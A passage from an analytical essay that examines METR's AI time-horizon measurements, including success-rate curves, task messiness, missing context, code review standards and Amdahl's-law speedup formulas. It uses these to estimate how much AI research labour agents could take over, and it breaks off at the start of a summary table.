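If a is 1, this is Ord's original model. If a is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. When a is low, an agent does better than Ord's model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, so its 80% and 99% horizons are shorter than it predicts.

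The three curves give very different results for an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50%:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Weibull, a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 76 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Delay for 99% | 22 months | 28 months | 37 months |

The longest and shortest horizons differ by a factor of about two at 80% reliability and by a factor of 17 at 99%. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull gave a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's type of curve did, a wider difference than these rounded slopes give. METR's curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

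Zhao disputes part of Ord's new conclusion. If each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, successes on longer tasks come increasingly from those with lower rates. The combined success curve then falls more and more slowly, even though no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. We can't tell from the success curve alone whether this is happening or the failure rate is falling during a task.

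Zhao therefore turned to METR's repeated runs and found no sign that the rate falls within a task. For the five strongest models in the original data, it seems to rise, as it would if errors compounded. But this result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data, including that agents treat a long task like a short one continued for longer. In the newer data, it also depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. A direct test would have agents attempt the same task at several lengths.

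If people choose tasks by length alone, the share they can delegate depends on the average success rate over all tasks of a given length. Ord's 47% is then optimistic, whatever happens within each task. If people can also recognize the easier tasks, the share no longer depends on that average alone. Jonas Moss fitted one curve for a task of typical difficulty and another for the average over all tasks of a given length. The second curve is flatter because it mixes tasks that agents nearly always complete with tasks they nearly always fail. According to Zhao, the choice between the two curves changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

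### Level and growth rate

If the ratio between two horizons stays the same, both have the same doubling time, and a stricter threshold delays every milestone by a fixed number of months. Tadepalli relies on this when he uses the 50% trend without choosing a threshold. He cites Kwa and colleagues, who found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. In Ord's model, the doubling times match because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. Using the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, Ord put the delay at about one year for 80% and four years for 99%. At 3.6 months per doubling, those delays shrink to about six months and just under two years.

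The match between the 50% and 80% trends is weaker evidence than it looks because METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. It derives both from one curve with two adjustable numbers. Kwa points out in his note that an agent that improves at tasks it completes only 20% of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Barry, and later Nguyen and Fithian, found that a single slope for all models predicts unseen results better than a separate slope for each. With a single slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so the two trends must grow at the same rate regardless of how agents perform.

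When the curves are fitted with separate slopes, the 50% and 80% horizons have recently grown at different rates. Between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year apart, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, doubling every 3.3 months, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, doubling every 5.5 months. If this difference is real and continues, the delay for an 80% threshold will keep growing, and a forecast based on the 50% trend will be too early by a widening margin. METR's data do not establish whether it is real, because the comparison spans two task suites and is distorted by the overly flat curves, so the difference may largely be an artefact.

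There is no trend to examine for time horizons at a 99% success rate. Kwa estimates that to measure them, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than its whole January suite contains. Even with 300 tasks, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible because of broken scoring, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR still expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, but this is an extrapolation from the 50% and 80% figures.

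The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes also makes horizons at strict thresholds unstable. Two of the three 99% horizons in the table above lie in it. A tiny change in the required success rate, or in the agent, can move the horizon from one end of that stretch to the other.

### When the success curve is almost flat

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found that success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that the time horizon depends almost entirely on the success threshold chosen. Their title names two ways in which automation could advance. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply with task length, so a better model suddenly makes a range of longer tasks feasible. In a rising tide, success falls only slightly with task length, so a better model does slightly better on tasks of all lengths.

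The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, used GPT-4 to select O\*NET database tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote 12,078 examples of 6,648 such tasks, and five of 41 language models answered each example. People with experience of the work reported how long it takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a manager could use the answer without edits. Most tasks take a person between one and 10 hours, and a few take more than a week.

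Across all models, 60% of the answers were usable without edits. That rate fell by only about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures), the slope is −0.27 per tenfold increase, compared with the −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues got from METR's original data. METR's curves for individual models are steeper still, falling by 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 2 per tenfold increase. The −1.08 slope is probably shallower than these because it pools weak and strong models. In the MIT data, fitting each model separately did not generally make the curves steeper.

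With such a flat curve, a small improvement in success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. Near a 60% success rate, doubling the horizon requires a gain of about 14 percentage points on METR's curve but only two on the curve from Mertens and colleagues. They found that the length of tasks the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. Yet success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

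Extending their slope shows that a horizon can describe such work very badly. A model that succeeds on 70% of 90-minute tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 2,000 hours, which is a full working year and far longer than most of the tasks in the study. Its 80% horizon would be about a minute, and the study's own estimate of the 80% horizon for the best models never exceeds about five minutes. Nearly all the work would be delegable with a hard cut-off at 50%, but almost none of it with a cut-off at 80%. The success-weighted share of the hours in the 16-hour example would be about 66%. The distribution of task durations would hardly matter, because the share would still be 61% even if every task took 40 hours.

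A flatter curve also makes the delay between reaching 50% and 80% reliability much longer. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about eight months. On the flat curve, the two are 17 doublings apart, which takes almost four years even at 2.7 months per doubling. If progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025, the study projects that by 2030 models will give minimally acceptable answers 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks of this kind. Those rates would meet an 80% threshold but often not a 98% one.

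The reason the two studies disagree is less clear. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, and the slope stayed steep, at −0.99. Errors in the reported task times would flatten their own curve, but the times would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of task matters, because METR's tasks mostly have one correct outcome, while theirs allow many acceptable answers.

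The models also had to answer in at most 700 words, and a short text that a rater would accept may not replace several days of work. The limit could also have worsened their performance on long tasks, which would have made the curve steeper, but most answers were well under 700 words.

AI research includes work that resembles METR's tasks, such as getting a training program to run, and work closer to the MIT study's tasks, such as drafting a research plan. Computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of −0.29 in the MIT study, so technical subject matter alone does not make the curve steep. METR's curve is still the better guide for work that agents carry out with tools and whose output either runs or doesn't. For written work that someone has to judge, a success rate at each task length is more informative than a horizon. The MIT study measured those rates under favourable conditions,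 because its prompts contained all the information the models needed.

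## How messy real research work lowers the share

Research tasks are rarely specified as fully as the prompts in the MIT study. A researcher who wants to know why a new model is worse at arithmetic than the last one may start with a suspicion, a folder of old results and a colleague who remembers something relevant. An agent given the same job must first work out what the question is, and it can't run a program to check whether it has found the answer. METR's tasks leave out most of these difficulties, so a horizon measured on them overstates how much messy work people can delegate.

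### METR's sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such conditions matter. They listed 16 properties that they expected to make tasks harder for agents and to be more common in real work than in their own tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of the 16 each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has.

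A task is resource-limited, for example, if the agent can use up something it can't replace, such as a fixed number of guesses, and the result depends on using it wisely. A task is hard to reset if the agent can't easily return to the starting point after a wrong turn. Another factor is whether a fairly weak worker in the field would have more than a one-in-five chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the job. Other factors include whether the situation is novel, whether the surroundings change while the agent works, whether the task requires real-time coordination, and whether it comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified.

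METR's tasks scored 3.2 for messiness on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which would make it messier than any task in the suite.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to guess a hidden function, and every test of a guess carried a penalty. Agents also tended to assume they knew how to do a task. In one, they had a file describing the programming interface they needed, but typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error.

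On a success curve with the usual slope of 0.6, an agent near its horizon loses eight percentage points when a task becomes about one and a half times as long, so one point of messiness is roughly equivalent to that increase in length. A task that scores a little under four points above the average is therefore about as hard as an average task four times its length. If the same rule extends to research papers, a paper is as hard as an average task 9 to 90 times its length. At METR's current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would take about 11 months to grow ninefold and just under two years to grow ninetyfold.

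The range for a research paper is a guess, because it extends a line fitted to messiness scores of 8 or less. Messiness also explains only a quarter of the variation in success that task length leaves unexplained. Kwa and colleagues add that they chose factors they thought would trouble the agents of the time, so the scores may predict later models' success less well.

#### Progress on the messier tasks

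A forecast depends more on whether agents improve as quickly on messy tasks as on clean ones. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by Transformer, Nathan Witkin draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same comparison. He writes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are more realistic. The 30% figure probably describes the longer messy tasks. It cannot apply to the short ones, where success rose by 40 points and so must have reached at least 40%. Messy tasks in the suite also tend to be long, so a low success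 rate on them reflects both length and messiness.

Witkin is right that the success rate on messy work matters, and a reader who saw only METR's headline horizon would overestimate what agents could do with such work. But a low success rate in early 2025 is little evidence of how fast the rate was rising. METR found equal progress on the messier and tidier halves of its task suite, but the suite's messiness scores average 3.2 and stop at 8. Even the messier half is therefore mostly tidy work, so the finding is only modest evidence about tasks that score 12.

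### Whose hours a horizon represents

Unlike messiness, which is a property of the task, context depends on what the worker already knows. Kwa and colleagues define it as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. Someone who maintains a program may guess the cause of a fault from earlier faults, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. Even a highly skilled worker with low context lacks this knowledge.

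METR times low-context people, so anyone who compares its horizons with a laboratory's own timesheets has to convert insiders' hours into outsiders' hours.

In the small comparison on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which seems to provide a conversion factor. The paper also has a comparison from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI had people estimate how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, and METR timed contractors on six of the fixes.

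| Work | Time for someone who knows the code | Contractor's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: repair a plotting error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 |
| METR: part of another issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 |
| METR: add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 |
| METR: change a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min, still needing changes | 5.6 |
| SWE-bench: four short fixes | about 4 min (estimate) | 33 min (average) | 8.4 |
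| SWE-bench: two longer fixes | about 2 h (estimate) | 2 h 12 min (average) | 1.1 |

The ratio falls as the work gets longer, while the extra time stays between about ten and 95 minutes. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a multiple of the task's length. METR's recordings of 50 human attempts fit this explanation, since on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer.

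If insiders are always five times as fast as outsiders, a 16-hour horizon covers only 3.2 hours of insiders' work, and the delegable share in the running example falls below 26%. If outsiders instead need an extra hour and a half for any task, the same horizon covers 14.5 hours of insiders' work, and the share is still 86%.

We can't settle this with ten tasks, most of them tiny. METR's longest issue took a maintainer almost four hours, and there is no contractor time to compare with that. Explaining a project that relies on two years of failed experiments may take far more than 90 minutes. Still, the available times don't support dividing every horizon by 5 or 18, as a simple reading of the comparison would suggest.

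They also weaken one of Witkin's arguments about the trend. He expects that engineers with the right expertise would shorten the long tasks in METR's suite much more than the short ones. The long horizons of recent models would then shrink the most, so the doubling time would be longer than METR reports. In the table, the short tasks shrink most, so horizons would grow faster when measured in insiders' hours than in outsiders'. METR did find a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, about 70 days compared with 143 on its own suite for models from 2024, and suspects that the times for easy fixes are the reason.

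Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. But METR also gave the fastest successful person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time spent on it, or four hours' pay on a typical four-hour task. Each task had only about three successful attempts, so people had a real chance of winning the bonus, and it is hard to say which incentive was stronger.

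Context should matter less as horizons grow, because learning a project is itself a task. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees take about that long to start producing useful work. An agent with a one-month horizon might likewise be able to learn the context on the job, but only if the laboratory has written the information down or someone can answer the agent's questions. Kwa points out in his January note for METR that no task in METR's suite lets an agent ask a person anything. He concludes that even if an agent had a three-year horizon, we would not know whether it could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's feedback.

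### Code that passes its tests

A program that scores an agent's code usually checks whether the code works. A colleague who has to maintain the code also wants it to be readable, covered by tests and consistent with the rest of the project. METR used the colleague's standard when it gave agents issues from its own code.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and usually made at least five attempts at each of six tasks. METR's maintainers reviewed the results as they would a colleague's work. They scored code 0 if it needed fundamental changes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 if they could accept it despite small blemishes, and 1 if it needed no changes.

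All three models averaged 0.02 or less on four of the six pieces of work. The other two were both five-minute jobs for a maintainer. On the plotting error, o1 averaged 0.875, Claude 0.45 and GPT-4o 0.35. On the other, Claude averaged 1, o1 0.85 and GPT-4o 0. All three models failed at the maintainers' easiest job, adding simple comments to ten files, in about 30 attempts. The contractors had difficulty because they sometimes did not know a tool or statistical method that the project used, whereas the models knew the tools but could not keep track of the larger body of code.

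Reviewing took 3.5 minutes per attempt. For a job that takes a maintainer 20 minutes, the break-even success rate is therefore under 18%, ignoring the time to write instructions. The agents scored 0 on both 20-minute jobs. These models are two years old, so the scores are out of date, and the test is more useful as an example of how to grade work without an automatic scorer. It also shows why METR seldom does so, since reliable grading needs maintainers, whose time is scarcest. Reviews by different maintainers correlated at about 0.9, but reviews by contractors correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6.

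In August 2025, METR compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Agents often wrote code that scored well but was not ready to use because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was of poor quality. METR suggests this partly explains why AI tools had raised programmers' productivity less than expected from benchmark results.

Code that fails a review can still save time. Suppose an agent passes the automatic tests on 60% of a team's four-hour jobs, and instructing it and checking its work take half an hour per job. If every passing result is usable as is, delegating saves an average of 1.9 hours per job. If every passing result needs an hour of tidying up, it saves 1.3 hours. A reviewer who could only accept or reject would reject all of those untidy results, giving the agent a success rate of zero, even though two thirds of the saving remains. A low acceptance rate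 therefore overstates the loss when repairs are small, but is accurate when a repair takes as long as writing the code.

Tests can also overstate agents' abilities when solutions are public. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in METR's original suite. Eleven of those 35 have published solutions, and another ten contain tasks that are public without solutions, so models could have seen these tasks or solutions during training. Agents would not have this advantage on a laboratory's unpublished research. However, METR's own issues were private, and agents did about as well on them as the contractors' times predicted. This is some evidence against a large effect, though it comes from only six issues.

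### Other domains

In July 2025, METR compared nine existing benchmarks and found much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight than for science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Those three all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of failures had been traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons for computer use grew at a similar rate, so they were about two years behind the others.

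Tesla's driving software improved far more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, though METR had to measure it by a different method. In other cases, length had little relation to difficulty. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether o1 could do it, even though price should roughly follow the hours a job takes.

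The computer-use results are consistent with a fixed gap from software, while the gap between driving and software was growing. METR found no domain in which progress had clearly stalled, but it warns that all the benchmarks except driving are somewhat artificial. It also says it doesn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real work is, or whether that gap is constant or grows over time.

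AI agents are even further from taking over physical work. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Most AI research needs little physical work, so this weakness affects the share less than the results for planning and judgment do.

### Long work with an exact target

In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software. Agents completed some jobs that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a program with 16,000 lines of code. At the time, the longest horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours.

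The results are less contradictory than they seem. On METR's success curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 16% chance of completing an 80-hour task, so it should complete some of them. MirrorCode's jobs are also exceptionally well specified. The new program has to do what the old one does, and the agent can compare the two as often as the test allows. It never has to decide what is worth building. These jobs are cleaner than the average task in METR's suite, and the horizon for them is probably longer.

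MirrorCode is evidence against the idea that length alone stops agents. If agents can stay on track through the equivalent of several weeks of work when the target is exact, they probably struggle with a messy two-day job because it is messy. Some AI research also has exact targets, such as moving a training program to new chips without changing its results. A laboratory could delegate this kind of work to agents well before their horizon on METR's suite suggested it, although nobody has published how many research hours it accounts for.

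### METR's tests of judgment

The METR update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tests of work without a settled goal. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

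Designing evaluations is a good test because it is a real part of AI research and the judges do it for a living. Rating arguments resembles how a researcher decides which of several explanations to take seriously. Both tests cover work that determines what everyone else in a laboratory does next. The arguments may come from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) also used in September, in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*.

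Although the result for evaluation design was "none", METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently clear the bar without being good enough for METR to want it. The models have improved in a year, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a growth rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on work this hard to check.

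Companies may also find it harder to improve models' performance on messy work, because they train heavily on tasks that a program can grade. Kwa says METR can therefore avoid overstating the models' abilities only by building gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own, which he calls hard.

### A discount or a ceiling

There are two simple ways to include messiness in the calculation of the delegable share. A discount divides the horizon by a fixed number d, on the assumption that a messy task is as hard for an agent as a clean one d times as long. A ceiling removes a fraction e of all research hours, on the assumption that agents can't do that work at any horizon. With the hard cut-off and the same notation as before, the shares are

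discount: 1 − F₀ × (h / (d × h₀))^(−k)

ceiling: (1 − e) × (1 − F₀ × (h / h₀)^(−k))

In the running example, a discount of four reduces the 16-hour horizon to four hours. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the hours, so the delegable share falls from 88% to 26%. But at the present pace, the horizon doubles twice in about seven months, which would undo the discount.

A ceiling that excludes 30% of the hours reduces the share from 88% to 62%. This is a much smaller loss at first, but the share can never exceed 70%, however many more times the time horizon doubles.

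A third possibility is that the gap widens. In the last column of the table, the horizon for messy work starts with the same discount of four but takes twice as long to double.

| Horizon on test tasks | Date on the present trend | No correction | Discount of four | 30% out of reach | Discount of four, half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | July 2026 | 88% | 26% | 62% | 26% |
| 32 hours | October 2026 | 95% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
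| 64 hours | February 2027 | 98% | 88% | 69% | 70% |
| 128 hours | May 2027 | 99.2% | 95% | 69% | 81% |

The discount lowers the share more than the ceiling does for only about three months. By May 2027, people are left with 5% of present research hours under the discount and 31% under the ceiling. A forecaster who chooses one of these forms because it gives a plausible share today is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, how much work will be left for people a year later.

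When tasks are weighted by the chance of success, the two corrections give even closer results at the start. The discount lowers the share from 69% to 43%, and the ceiling lowers it to 48%. A single measurement of how much work agents can take over in a laboratory would hardly distinguish 43% from 48%. After three doublings, the share is 79% with the discount and 64% with the ceiling.

#### Evidence for each

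METR's results on messier tasks and on computer use support a discount, because in both cases agents started at a lower level but improved about as fast as on other tasks. The effect of missing context also fits a discount, or even a correction that shrinks as tasks get longer. The main weakness of this evidence is that it still comes from tests with clear answers.

The evidence for a ceiling comes mainly from the judgment tests. Current models have not produced any evaluation design that METR's staff wanted, even though the models' horizons on other work are about a week. If horizons were all that mattered, agents should have managed at least the designs that take a person a few hours. But the models have improved since last year, so a ceiling that holds in 2026 may not hold in 2028.

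Naam makes the best case that the gap between benchmarks and real research work is widening. At an 80% success rate, he found that benchmark-based estimates of time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's, for the same models. He also finds that the gap has been growing since June.

A modest ceiling on agents' success rate could produce a 33-fold gap in time horizons, so the gap may not call for a 33-fold discount. Suppose that agents cannot do 19% of tasks at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, they would have to succeed on 0.80 / 0.81, or 98.8%, of the others. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, the 98.8% horizon is about 32 times shorter than the 80% horizon. If agents could not do 20% of tasks, they would have no 80% horizon, however capable they were at the rest.

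The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts. A 33-fold discount disappears after five doublings of the time horizon, or about 18 months, whereas an 81% ceiling remains but leaves a high share of the work delegable today. The ratio at an 80% success rate is not enough to distinguish between them, but success rates at each task length could be. On the shortest tasks, the success rate would stay near 81% if there is a ceiling and approach 100% if there is a discount.

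Neither correction explains a growing gap if both stay the same size and the success curve keeps its slope. Agents must then be improving more slowly on real work than on tests, as we would expect from the companies' focus on gradable tasks. But June to October covers only about one doubling of the horizon, and the benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are extrapolated. A second year of such figures would be far more convincing.

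Witkin would reject all of these corrections. He thinks that the flaws in METR's data compound unpredictably, so no adjustment can fix the graph, and that researchers should look for better information elsewhere. METR had not commented on his arguments when Transformer published them. In his note, Kwa answers much the same criticisms in general terms. He accepts that the tasks are cleaner than real work, that the human times depend on debatable choices and that individual horizons are imprecise, but he stands by the growth rate, which such errors hardly change.

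Kwa's defence works for software tasks like those METR tests. It does not cover the delegable share, which depends on the level of the horizon and on work outside METR's suite. Witkin's objections are stronger there, but without the measurements a forecaster would know less about the large part of research that does resemble METR's tasks.

The most defensible approach is to correct for each kind of work separately. Suppose half of a laboratory's hours go to clean tasks like METR's, 35% to messy tasks that call for a discount of four, and 15% to decisions that agents cannot yet make well. In the running example, the delegable share is then 53%, with 44 points from the clean work and 9 from the messy work. After METR's horizon doubles three times, the share is 83%, close to its limit of 85%. Nearly all of the remaining 17% consists of the decisions agents cannot yet make well, so further growth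 in the horizon would hardly raise the share. The forecast would then depend on how quickly models improve at tasks like designing an evaluation.

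## From delegable share to research speedup

Suppose agents can take over a share f of present research hours, and the work they take over costs people no time at all. The staff can then do the same research in 1 − f of the hours, so

labour speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be split among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the new problems a person has to think through correspond to the part that can't be split. If such problems make up half the work, adding agents can at most double the pace.

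In the 16-hour example, the hard cut-off gave a delegable share of 88%, which gives a labour speedup of 8.3. Kwa uses the same law in his February 2026 model for METR, where an automated fraction of 25% to 50% gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2. He calls it a deliberately conservative assumption, because it doesn't allow extra automated work to make up for a shortage of human work. But the law also assumes that delegated work takes up none of anyone's time, which raises the estimated speedup.

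### The human time that delegated work still takes

In practice, people still spend time prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing some code by hand. Kwa writes in his January note for METR that measuring this time would require screen recordings or detailed logs from programming software.

If these activities add up to a fraction c of the time the task used to take, the formula becomes

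labour speedup = 1 / (1 − f + c × f)

Suppose a researcher delegates an eight-hour task. She spends 20 minutes on the instructions, 10 minutes waiting with nothing else to do, an hour checking the result and half an hour repairing it. This takes two hours of her time, so c is 25%. If all delegated work is like this, the speedup at a share of 88% falls from 8.3 to 2.9. The speedup could not exceed 1 / c, which is 4, even if agents could take on every task. If supervision takes only 10% of the original time, the speedup is 4.8 and the limit is 10.

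METR (2026) published an exploratory analysis in February that comes close to measuring c. It covers 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven METR technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR estimated how long the staff spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several agents were running. GPT-5 then read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed without AI. Failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

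The estimated time without AI was between 1.5 and 13 times the time people spent, depending on the person. An hour's worth of delegated work therefore took between five and 40 minutes of human time, which puts c between 8% and 67%. The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents lets people use time they would otherwise spend waiting, though METR can't tell from these data whether it caused the larger savings.

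The true values of c are probably higher. METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones and found that GPT-5's were usually too long. The ten-minute windows can also miss human time. If someone reads code for half an hour between two messages, the windows count only part of it. METR calls its ratios a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, partly because people used the agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

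### How AI changes what people work on

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure uplift, the gain in productivity from AI. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do their pre-AI work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth with AI.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents, which take one hour each, and four hours making code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time per code change to one hour. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 code changes to four of each.

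| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8 | 67% |
| Value | The square root of documents × code changes rises from 1.8 to 4 | 124% |
| New tasks | The new day's work would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8 | 200% |

The square root is METR's assumption about what the output is worth. Other assumptions would give a different gain in value, but under fairly general conditions the gain lies between those on old and new tasks. The main condition is that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. If AI halves the time for a task that takes up half the day and speeds up nothing else, the gain is between 33% and 50%. This range widens as AI becomes much better at some tasks than at others.

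The delegable share is measured in hours of work before AI, so Amdahl's law gives the gain on old tasks, which is a low estimate of the gain in value. METR's transcripts measure the gain on new tasks, which is a high estimate. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, four times as fast as without it, and four hours in meetings. The day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so METR puts the total gain at 2.5 times. But if coding took up half of an eight-hour day before AI, that day's work now takes one hour of coding and four of meetings, a gain of only 1.6 times.

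Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's article, show that the gain on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. The overstatement is worst for what they call Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have done without AI but people do often once AI makes them quick. One of the two began building apps for himself when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each would once have taken him months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. Kwa (2026) has seen the same at METR, where people now redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. For this reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of how many hours OpenAI's Codex code would have taken without AI as an upper bound on the time saved.

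People also change what they do within a single kind of work. METR makes this objection to a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, who found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks (weighted by wages) and finished them in a fifth of the time. They inferred a productivity gain of about 17%. But the translations people give to Claude, for example, may be the easy ones, and the fivefold speedup may not apply to the rest of a translator's work. Any list of research tasks has the same problem. If agents can do only the easiest third of debugging, counting all debugging as delegable overstates the share.

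### How well one kind of work replaces another

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its different tasks in fixed proportions, so twice as many experiments are useless without twice as much analysis. In practice, a laboratory with plenty of cheap experiments might need less careful planning. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for fixed proportions and rises as one kind of work becomes a better replacement for another. In an analysis of coding at Anthropic, Kwa uses a standard formula that allows for any σ except 1:

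labour speedup = [f × g^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here f is the delegable share, whereas in Kwa's analysis it is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. g is how many times faster people get through the delegable work, which is 1 / c. When σ is zero, the speedup formula is the same as the earlier one with supervision time. As σ approaches 1, it becomes g^f.

If the delegable share is 88% and supervision takes 25% of the original time, the speedup is 2.9 with an elasticity (σ) of 0, 3.2 with 0.61 and 3.4 with 1. The elasticity makes little difference here because the delegated work is still limited by people's time. If supervision takes 10% of the original time, the speedups are 4.8, 6.6 and 7.6.

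#### Tadepalli's upper bound

Without any supervision, g can grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the term for delegated work then disappears and the speedup approaches

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli derives this expression as the most research a fixed human staff could produce with unlimited AI labour, relative to what it produces alone. With his σ of 0.61 and a share of 88%, the bound is about 230. People put all their time into the remaining 12% of the work, so that work gets 8.3 times as much labour as before. The other factor of 28 comes from unlimited automated work, which partly makes up for the scarcity of human work.

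No laboratory has unlimited AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, computing power is fixed and research output cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour. At a share of 88%, his equation gives 10.9 times as much research if the available AI labour equals ten times the staff, and 59 times as much if it equals a hundred times the staff. Research approaches the bound of 230 times only with far more AI labour than that, none of it needing supervision. The bound therefore shows how much the remaining human work limits research, and is not a forecast of the speedup.

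The bound also depends heavily on σ. Tadepalli uses a range from 0 to 0.83. At a share of 88%, the bound rises from 8.3 when σ is 0 to about 260,000 when σ is 0.83. His value of 0.61 comes from GATE, an economic model of automation by Epoch AI, and he notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks.

Kwa gets some indirect evidence about σ from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. If σ were zero and researchers used to spend half their time coding, their code output could at most double, because all their other work would have to keep pace. Anthropic reports that code output per contributor rose eightfold. Kwa concludes that σ between coding and other research work is at least 0.5, provided that researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding. The evidence is weaker if much of the new code is padding or barely useful. It also concerns only coding, and extra code may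 be a poor substitute for good decisions about what to study.

### The running example

The table applies these formulas to an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The rows differ only in how the earlier sections obtained the delegable share.

| Basis of the share | Delegable share | Amdahl's law | With 25% supervision | Upper bound, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
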